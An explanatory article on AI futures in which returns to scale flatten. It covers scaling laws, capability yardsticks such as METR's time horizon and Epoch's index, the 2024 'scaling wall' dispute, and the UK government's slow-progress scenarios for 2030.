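# AI futures in which scaling stops paying: plateau and diminishing-returns scenarios

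## What it means for returns to scale to flatten

In plateau and diminishing-returns scenarios, artificial intelligence stops improving, or improves much more slowly, because bigger models and longer training no longer help much. The AI industry has based its spending on the opposite expectation. Developers have more than quadrupled the computing power ("compute") behind leading models each year since 2010, and *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), treats the growth of compute, model size and data as the central driver of the last decade's progress. Measured abilities are still climbing as of late 2026, so these scenarios describe a possible future. They are hard to judge, partly because people mean several different things when they say that AI has hit a wall.

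### Where a model's abilities come from

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers have the model predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Pretraining takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so doubling both the number of parameters and the amount of text quadruples the computation.

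Post-training follows pretraining and shapes what a model can do. In some of it, the model trains on examples of good answers. Much of the recent gain comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. This method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning has its own returns to scale. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a study of whether current trends can last through the decade, notes that more compute for reinforcement learning also produces better reasoning models.

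Inference compute is the computing power a finished model uses while it answers. A developer can raise it by letting the model write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it replies, which is how OpenAI's o1 improved on GPT-4o, the model it was built on. Developers pay for a training run once and for inference at every use. Disappointing gains from pretraining do not necessarily mean disappointing gains from post-training or inference. When employees of three large developers told reporters in 2024 that new models had fallen short, the companies shifted effort towards post-training and inference, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a news summary from that time.

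### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that links a model's prediction error to the resources behind it. A common form is

L(C) = E + a·C^(−α)

C is the training compute. L(C) is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. (A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in seven.) E is the floor, the error that no amount of compute removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly from what came before it. The gap above the floor, L − E, is the reducible error. The positive constant a sets the size of this gap, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

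Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put the exponent for compute at about 0.05. At that value, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which removes about 11% of it. If the reducible error starts at 100 units, the first tenfold increase removes 10.9 units, the second 9.7 and the third 8.6, and each step uses ten times as much compute as the one before. Halving the reducible error would take about a million (2^20) times the compute. Epoch AI expected the largest models of 2030 to use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of its study. At this exponent, that increase would remove about 29% of the reducible error.

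Diminishing returns are therefore built into the scaling law and occur even when it holds.

The 11% is an illustration, not a constant. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curve without a floor, so in their fit the cut applies to the whole error. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys later work and reports an exponent near 0.05 in nearly all the studies that omit the floor. Subtracting a positive floor from the same data makes the remainder fall proportionally faster, which gives a larger exponent. The slope also differs between experimental set-ups, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats the law as a local empirical model rather than a theorem. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend at the top of their range, though they added that the curve must flatten before the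 error reaches zero.

### Three events that people call a wall

Extra compute could start to reduce prediction error by less than the scaling law implies. A shortage of text is one obvious cause. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid a performance penalty, and that returns diminish if either model size or data stays fixed while the other grows. Developers can test for a departure from the law by using smaller runs to forecast a large model's loss. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss this way, by fitting a scaling law that included a minimum loss to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. If a model's loss were clearly higher than such a forecast, that would be evidence that returns were falling below the law.

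Graphs are treacherous here. On ordinary axes a power law looks as if it is going flat even while it holds exactly. On logarithmic axes it becomes a straight line,

log(L − E) = log a − α·log C,

but only once someone has subtracted the floor. Plot the total error instead and the line bends as it nears E, although nothing in the law has failed.

Alternatively, error could keep falling without models becoming more useful. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the theories offered to explain scaling laws do not guarantee practically useful gains. One argument for expecting such a gap is that models mostly memorise and interpolate, and that their vast knowledge compensates for weak reasoning. If so, their abilities could stop improving until they acquire a more flexible and data-efficient kind of reasoning. Other researchers dispute this, and Hobbs and colleagues cite evidence that advanced models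 do carry out key elements of reasoning.

A gap can also open between test scores and useful work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay of November 2026, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage far shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks (standardised tests for AI systems) imply, and that the difference is growing. Even by its account, the length of task that OpenAI's systems handle internally was still rising between June and October, though much more slowly than forecast. This is evidence against reading benchmark trends as trends in useful work, but it does not yet show a stall. Epoch AI's study found some evidence in software engineering and biology that progress on benchmarks correlates with progress in real work.

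Scaling could also stop because the next step costs more than anyone will pay, even if the scaling law still holds and abilities are still rising. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, said in 2024 that the cost of training a model could go from as much as $100 million to $100 billion within a few years. Epoch AI counts a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a departure from trend before 2030, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips or power. It also thinks spending on that scale could pay for itself if AI automates a significant share of economic tasks. Funding therefore depends on how useful the models are, and if error keeps falling but usefulness doesn't keep up, funding could run out well before the error curve bends.

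### Plateau and slowdown

Whatever the cause, the result could be a plateau, in which the best systems improve little or not at all for years, or a slowdown, in which they keep improving at a clearly lower rate. Hobbs and colleagues describe a scenario for each. In "Progress Stalls", the abilities of the most advanced systems stay largely unchanged while existing systems spread, and in "Progress Slows", incremental gains continue.

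Differences in the rate of progress compound over time. Suppose, for illustration, that the best system can complete tasks that take a skilled person one day. If that length doubles every four months, it will reach 512 days after three years. If it doubles once a year, it will reach eight days. In a plateau, it will still be one day. The threefold slowdown leaves systems far behind the original trend, but the result is still closer to continued progress than to a plateau, because a system that can complete a week's work has uses that one limited to a day's work does not.

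### Two yardsticks and their faults

Telling which of these is happening requires a measure of ability that can still register gains as models improve. Ordinary benchmarks cannot show further progress once the best models score near 100%.

The time horizon comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, which introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do them against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

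P(success) = σ(β·(log h − log t))

In this formula, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its input is zero. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them; agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's success rate can also differ widely between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

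METR's estimates become less certain for the most capable models, because it needs tasks that a model fails to find the limit of the model's ability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, its estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR had already increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026), but it still called estimates above 16 hours unreliable. In November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new tasks are much longer, and some require judgment. METR's staff also had evaluations designed by AI models but found none of them useful, according to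 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

Horizons also depend on the kind of work. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, as one of the original paper's main authors wrote in a METR note on the measure's limits (2026). Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects more broadly that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed too small and unrepresentative a group of people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those human times included. A systematic error as large as the spread between individuals changed horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variation tested. The analysis could not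 test whether stronger people did the harder tasks, which would bias the results. The stable doubling time is mostly good news for detecting a stall, because a stall is a change in the trend rather than the level.

Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, finds that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so the time-horizon trend could show rapid growth and then a slowdown even if AI progress is steady.

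The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, gets round the exhaustion of single benchmarks by stitching many together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assume that

score = σ(k·(A − D))

where A is the model's ability, D the benchmark's difficulty and k the steepness with which scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Few models have taken every test, but enough have taken overlapping ones for a computer to find the values of A, D and k that best reproduce all the known scores. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. There is no maximum, and a value means nothing except by comparison with another.

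The index's weak point is that it reduces a model's abilities to a single number, which Ho and colleagues concede cannot fully capture them. Their fit underestimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's coding score and overestimates Gemini 2.0 Flash's. A single number still works tolerably because benchmark scores correlate strongly, as Epoch AI notes in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*. Developers can inflate the index by training towards popular benchmarks. Conversely, if nobody supplied harder tests, the best models would all score near full marks, and the index could plateau while their abilities kept improving.

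Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in a straight line with their ability score (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). When the ECI launched, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. Steady gains on the index therefore mean exponential gains in task length, so anyone claiming that AI is "slowing" needs to say which measure they are using. Agreement between the two measures is also weaker confirmation than it seems. Both rely on tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning works best, so both could keep rising while ability at less checkable work stayed flat.

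### What a scenario set is for

Past measurements don't settle what will happen in the next few years, but governments still have to plan. A scenario set is a group of contrasting futures written so that planners can test a policy against each one. A power-station programme that makes sense only if training runs keep growing will look bad in a scenario where scaling stalls, while a training scheme for civil servants might be useful in every scenario. In its study, Epoch AI instead extends current trends to 2030 and defends the result as a baseline forecast.

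Scenario sets usually don't include probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues, who combined a literature review, expert interviews, foresight methods and trend extrapolation, say they left them out because the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict the pace of AI, and the evidence was too thin to rule out any of the four scenarios. Probabilities might also defeat the purpose, since readers who see 60% beside one future tend to plan for that one alone. But without them, readers can't distinguish a stall with a 5% chance from one with a 40% chance, and a ministry with a limited budget must estimate the probabilities itself. In such a document, calling a plateau plausible means only that the evidence does not exclude one.

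## The 2024 dispute over a scaling wall and how it turned out

In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported within about a week of one another that the leading AI developers were getting smaller gains from larger models than they had hoped. Many people concluded that progress was about to stall. That conclusion can now be checked against two years of newer models.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of large language models, had already written in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. Deep learning covers every method that trains neural networks with many layers, so he was criticising the field's whole approach. In April 2024 he argued more narrowly that large language models had reached diminishing returns. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* (2024) credits him with the phrase, but interprets the November evidence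 as showing only that returns to scaling up pretraining were levelling off.

### What the reports claimed

The Information reported on Orion, OpenAI's planned next flagship model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff in May that he expected it to be significantly better than the last one. Employees who had used or tested Orion said it beat OpenAI's earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. It was better at language but perhaps no better at coding, and it might cost more to run. The Information's sources blamed a shortage of good data. OpenAI had tried to fill the gap with synthetic data (text that AI models generate), which made the new model too much like the old ones.

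Reuters interviewed Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and left to start a rival, Safe Superintelligence. The widely repeated line that results from scaling up pretraining had "plateaued" is the reporters' paraphrase. They quoted him directly as calling the 2010s the age of scaling and adding, "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." He was talking about only one stage of training, and he evidently thought developers could still scale something else.

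Bloomberg's report, which TechCentral reprinted in full, described disappointing results at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI had finished an initial round of training Orion in September, and two people said the model had missed the company's target. It did poorly on coding questions it had not been trained on, partly because of a lack of coding data. Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than its predecessor, but by less than expected for its size and cost. Bloomberg's reporters added that even modest improvements might not justify the expense.

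These are claims about usefulness and value for money. None of the three stories gave a figure for any model's prediction error or compared one with a forecast, so they contained no evidence that the scaling law had failed. Their sources judged progress against the previous jump between generations, but not always the same jump. The Information's sources compared Orion's improvement with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Bloomberg's compared it with the smaller step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The scaling law itself predicts shrinking gains, so Orion could have been disappointing and still performed as the law predicted.

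### The replies

OpenAI declined to comment on the reports. Altman then posted "There is no wall" on X. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* (2024) observed that the post denied what people were inferring from the stories without disputing anything in them. An Anthropic spokesperson was more specific, saying that "we haven't seen any signs of deviations from scaling laws", according to TIME's *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (2024). Both that statement and Bloomberg's account of Claude 3.5 Opus can be true, because a model can match its forecast error and still not be worth its cost.

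Marcus told TIME that developers had made predictions from what they took to be mathematical laws and that "the systems are not meeting them". His claim went further than the news reports. He and Anthropic disagreed about a factual question that only the developers could check, and the developers weren't publishing their loss figures at the time.

Dario Amodei, who had helped write the original scaling-law paper before he founded Anthropic, was more cautious than his company's spokesperson. On a podcast that week, he called the laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing but wasn't certain they would. He named a data shortage as one thing that could derail progress.

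Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's o1, made the argument that later mattered most. He had told a conference in October that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds about a hand improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker has fixed rules and a clear score, so the same ratio may not hold for language. But the result showed why a developer might stop enlarging its models even if larger ones would still be better. Brown did expect cost to limit the scaling of training, because he doubted that anyone would train models costing hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars.

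Most of these people had something to gain from what they said. Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars. Sutskever's new company had much less computing power than its rivals, so it would have benefited if AI companies stopped competing on size.

Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?* (2024), thought the change of mood was based on very little new information. They argued that "scaling as usual" had ended with GPT-4 and its contemporaries, because developers had trained those models on most of the text that was easy to get. Further scaling would take new ideas, such as training on video itself instead of transcripts, and nobody outside the companies knew which ideas they had tried. They therefore thought it premature to call model scaling dead. They believed companies had suddenly become candid because more than two years had passed since GPT-4 finished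 training, which made it less convincing to say that its successor was merely late, and because o1 let them admit trouble without embarrassment. They expected inference compute to bring rapid gains in the short term, but more in some subjects than in others.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the missing giant

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and its reception largely matched the leaks. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) reports that Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster. GPT-4.5 is good evidence that a larger pretraining run was a poor way to improve coding ability in early 2025. It is weaker evidence about pretraining in general, because Claude 3.6 Sonnet was also a pretrained language model that had received further training.

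GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and disappointed some of the public. Each earlier numbered GPT model had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before. Continuing that pattern would have taken about 10^27 arithmetic operations of pretraining, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. If so, GPT-5's performance doesn't show what further scaling would have achieved.

Transformer gives two reasons for OpenAI's choice, and the simpler one is its limited supply of chips. You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 of the relevant processors at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 operations would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, so OpenAI would have had to use about half its stock for three months while also serving customers and running experiments. To release a model 100 times larger every two years, a company would have to multiply its computing capacity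 by ten every year, which You thinks is unrealistic. A release every three years would require about fivefold growth a year, which is still ambitious.

The other reason is that researchers had found ways to get more performance from the same compute, mainly by training models to reason. A company with a fixed stock of chips will use them where an additional chip improves performance most. If reinforcement learning offers a larger gain per chip than pretraining, pretraining runs will stop growing even if larger runs would still bring the gains the scaling law predicts, and outsiders won't be able to tell this apart from a scaling wall.

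The cheaper method also had diminishing returns. When OpenAI launched o1, it published a chart of test performance against computing time, with compute on a logarithmic axis, so each equal gain in score required multiplying the compute. OpenAI left the actual amounts off the axis. It charged six times as much for o1-preview as for GPT-4o. Obsolete expected the first systems able to do advanced research to cost more than the researchers they replaced.

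Even so, the gains of 2025 were large. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025), Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported that over the first ten months of the year, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%. On FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, the best score rose from about 10% to about 25%. They attributed these gains largely to better techniques rather than larger training runs. The improvement was greatest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which fits the uneven progress that Narayanan and colleagues had predicted.

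### What the capability measures did next

Long-run measures of AI ability started rising faster soon after late 2024. If AI as a whole had hit a wall then, they should have risen more slowly.

Understanding AI lists METR's estimates of the 50% time horizon: 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By these estimates, the horizon grew tenfold in the 21 months up to o1, doubling about every six months. Over the next 14 months it grew eighteenfold, doubling about every three and a half months. Even if the horizon for Opus 4.6 was only 5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, the doubling time after o1 was just under five months, still shorter than before. Fithian's finding about task difficulty makes the speedup more impressive, because it implies that progress beyond 40 minutes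 should have been harder than progress up to that point.

METR revised its estimates in January 2026 and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with 196 days for the whole series since 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth.

Progress on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index sped up earlier, in April 2024 by Epoch's estimate, seven months before the news reports and five months before OpenAI released a preview of o1. After that, the best score rose about 90% faster than before. The month is approximate, because a fitted turning point is only as exact as the spacing of the models around it, but the index was already speeding up when employees told reporters they were disappointed. The pace has held since then. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year, compared with roughly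 15 a year since April 2024.

More frequent releases could make progress appear to accelerate. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI guarded against this by preparing its data in four ways, one of which connects record-setting models with a line so that more frequent releases don't count as faster progress. Its broad conclusions held each time, though one of the four capability measures it examined showed no acceleration.

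### METR's study of Anthropic

Public measures miss whatever developers haven't released. On 5 November 2026 METR published a study of Anthropic based on internal data. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who expects very bad outcomes if AI development continues on its present course, quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

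The main evidence in the public version of the study is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thought the rate of progress had probably doubled for well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or near 3.

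The result depends partly on models that outsiders cannot test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. The technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. This helps explain why the study differs from Epoch AI's public index, which is steadier. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have seen one jump and otherwise a steady pace.

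METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's staff using AI in their own research, mostly as an assistant. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* (2026) mentions extra hiring as another possible cause. In informal polls, employees said the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

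METR gave reasons why 1.9 could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. The figure could also underestimate future progress if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no bottleneck in data, compute or algorithms that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

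A more serious weakness is that outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so it stood to benefit from a story of rapid progress. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its work but accepts access and free use of models from the companies it evaluates. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes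 it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

Still, even 1.3 is an acceleration, so none of the study's plausible values indicates a plateau. The study covers only one company and one kind of task.

### What the sceptics can still say

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's study, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published its report, in which an international panel assesses the field every five years. The panel's takeaways, listed in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), include that scaling is "running into data and compute constraints" and that this is moving the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute. Headlines presented the report as bad news for scaling, and *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) summarised it in stronger terms than the panel used, as finding that scaling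 is hitting limits.

That is a claim about scarce inputs, much like the one Bloomberg's sources made in 2024, and it doesn't imply that AI has stopped improving. In Smith's account of the same list, the panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expects the next five to be as surprising if the pace holds. Someone who cites AI100 as evidence of a coming plateau also has to argue that reasoning and inference compute will stop producing gains. They may, given what OpenAI's own chart implied about their cost.

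Ramez Naam, a technology writer, raises a different objection, that the measures that kept rising might be the wrong ones. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat while benchmark scores climbed. The later data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* suggest slow growth rather than none. Slow growth would still be a serious problem for forecasts that extend METR's curve. METR's study of Anthropic can't resolve his objection, because its central estimate also comes from well-specified tasks.

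Naam also doubts the returns to running many agents in parallel. A company can start a thousand copies of a model as easily as ten, but the extra copies can't speed up work that has to happen in order. Suppose agents can share out 80% of a project, and the remaining 20% is a chain of steps that each depend on the one before. Ten agents would finish the project about 3.6 times as fast as one, and a thousand would finish it just under 5 times as fast. No number of agents could finish it more than 5 times as fast. In AI research, the chain includes waiting for experiments, which need chips as well as ideas.

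*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that, after this kind of dilution, a 1.6-times gain in engineering speed becomes a gain of only 1.15 to 1.2 times in overall AI progress, because engineering is one part of the labour and labour is one input among several. The reasoning is sound, and there is a similar gap between the twelvefold figure from Anthropic's polls and METR's twofold estimate. The overall gain has grown, however. METR measured the output of the whole company, including the effects of waiting and coordination, and found it moving about twice as fast as before. Extra agents do bring diminishing returns, but by autumn 2026 these had not stopped the acceleration on tasks that a computer can check.

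### Whether pretraining had plateaued

Marcus's broad claim, that the systems as a whole had hit a wall, looks false on this evidence unless it turns out that they made almost no progress on real work. Sutskever's narrower claim has held up better, since the largest gains from 2024 to 2025 came from post-training and inference compute, as he seems to have expected. It is harder to establish whether additional pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains or developers had only stopped scaling it up.

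In late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by log-perplexity, another name for the loss, and released a series of OpenAI's own measurements. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), reads them as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The exception is the larger GPT-4.5, which had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the loss fell a lot between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. An unreleased model has an even lower loss.

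If that reading is right, the flat stretch was mostly a period in which OpenAI did not release models with much stronger pretraining. The exception was GPT-4.5, which had lower prediction error but did not impress users. In early 2025, then, lower error did not lead to a product that people wanted. The later improvement also counts against a permanent plateau in pretraining, though we can't tell from the loss alone whether it came from more compute, better data or better methods.

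One of the series' technical faults directly affects the flat stretch. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If the new tokenizer produces fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even when the model is no worse. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the chart would understate progress after GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI acknowledges that it used a small body of unseen text for the test.

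Anthropic's record is less clear. In spring 2026, its Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the trend line the company had fitted to its earlier models. That line rises 13.6 points a year, so Mythos was roughly five months ahead of the trend. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and withheld the details. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that Anthropic had enlarged or improved its pretraining, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026). Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), warned that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect a jump in training compute too large to repeat. METR later found that the faster progress lasted into the autumn without faster growth in compute, which weakens that worry.

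METR ruled out a faster increase in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but compute had been growing steadily since before October 2025, and that growth may account for a good part of the underlying rate of progress. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs and more spending on data. Those shares are guesses, and they don't separate pretraining from post-training, because a better algorithm can improve either. Anthropic's internal data include a breakdown of progress by compute, data and algorithms, but the company redacted it from METR's public report.

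## The UK government's slow-progress scenarios of 2023 and 2026

The British government has produced two sets of scenarios for AI in 2030, and both include futures in which progress slows. Its Government Office for Science, whose Foresight team helps departments with long-term planning, developed the first set in 2023 and published the second in June 2026. The Office used nearly the same method both times, but the slow scenarios changed a great deal because by 2026 it expected much more of AI even if progress slowed.

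### How the Office built its scenarios

The Government Office for Science built the first edition, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), from "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a lot for the future of AI and are very hard to predict. It identified 27 through workshops and desk research and grouped them into five: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. It then drew an axis for each of the five, with a plausible extreme at either end, giving 2^5, or 32, combinations of extremes.

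The team tested each outcome against all the others and discarded combinations that didn't make sense together. Each pair of outcomes, such as low capability with high use, occurs in eight of the 32 combinations, so ruling out one pair eliminates all eight. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Because they were choosing for variety, a scenario's selection is not evidence that it is likely.

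The Office also assumed that the British government would take no new action on AI, so that departments could test their policies against each future. The first edition left out benign futures because most of the experts the Office consulted thought a good outcome would require policy intervention.

The second edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), has a sixth axis because the Office decided to separate AI's effect on jobs from the extent of its use. The Office rewrote all five narratives and, as in the first edition, scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis.

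The first edition's publication date is unclear. The five scenarios appeared in short form in *Future risks of frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The paper promised a fuller report "shortly". That report has January 2024 on its cover, but the government's update log shows that officials added it to the paper's web page only on 28 April 2025. The Government Office for Science's second edition gives the publication date as 2025 in the main text, but a table near the end refers to the "Jan. 2024 report". In either case, the evidence is from 2023, when GPT-4 was among the best models available. By April 2025, OpenAI had been selling reasoning models for months.

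### "AI Disappoints"

In the first edition's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is somewhat better than in the early 2020s, but by less than many people expected. Systems write better text but still make mistakes where factual accuracy matters. They struggle with tasks that have many steps, including complex reasoning and high-quality video, and they usually need close human supervision. Some organisations use semi-autonomous agents, but only those that have overcome the practical difficulties of installing them.

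In the Government Office for Science's scenario, progress slows because of persistent problems with accuracy and output quality and a shortage of good data. A loss of funding then slows it further. In 2025 accuracy problems delay several high-profile systems, investors pull out, and the resulting "AI bust" causes a brief financial crisis. Many start-ups fail. Investors turn to nuclear fusion and quantum computing, where breakthroughs are starting to appear, and AI researchers despair because they think they could fix many of the problems if they had the money. All of this could happen even if the scaling law continued to hold.

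Firms gain little from AI. Many never organised their data for it and lack the skills to do so. Productivity improves only marginally, and most jobs don't change. Some companies stop telling customers that their products contain AI, for fear of putting them off.

Safety is one of the better parts of this future, because slow progress gives researchers time to make several breakthroughs. Criminals still use AI against vulnerable people, though, and inaccurate systems still make unsound decisions about them. The Office had 32 members of the public discuss all five scenarios in workshops. They wanted AI to be capable enough to bring real benefits, but were more comfortable with less capability if that made it safer.

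The scenario is mainly a warning to government against relying on AI to end Britain's long stagnation in productivity. The Office suggests that ministers might have to help firms overcome barriers to adoption and should consider preserving the country's AI skills and infrastructure in case larger advances come after 2030. Slow progress could make international agreement on regulation easier, but it could also lead governments to stop treating the subject as a priority. Regulators would also have the problem of identifying AI in products no longer marketed as AI.

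The Government Office for Science scores "AI Disappoints" 1 for capability, 1 for access (the tightly controlled end of the scale) and 4 for safety. These scores are surprising because the experts had judged low capability to fit best with open access and lower safety. They reasoned that open-source developers would catch up if the big laboratories slowed down, and that a wide variety of weaker systems would be hard to regulate. Only the second edition has a scenario with the combination the experts judged the best fit.

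### "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier"

In both slow scenarios of the 2026 edition, AI keeps improving quickly for some time, then slows after 2028. Both score 1 for capability and describe nearly the same AI abilities in 2030. Systems write nearly all code and outperform experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software engineering and cybersecurity. They match a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks but remain poor at original insight and open-ended work, and people still have to step in occasionally.

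Progress slows for different reasons in the two scenarios. In "Slow Burn", developers run into limits on compute, weaknesses in current model designs and a lack of good data for many kinds of specialised work. In "Open Frontier", geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and developers can't get enough computing power, so progress could slow even if returns to scale are as good as ever. "Slow Burn" is therefore more relevant to planners who want to know what happens if scaling itself stops producing gains.

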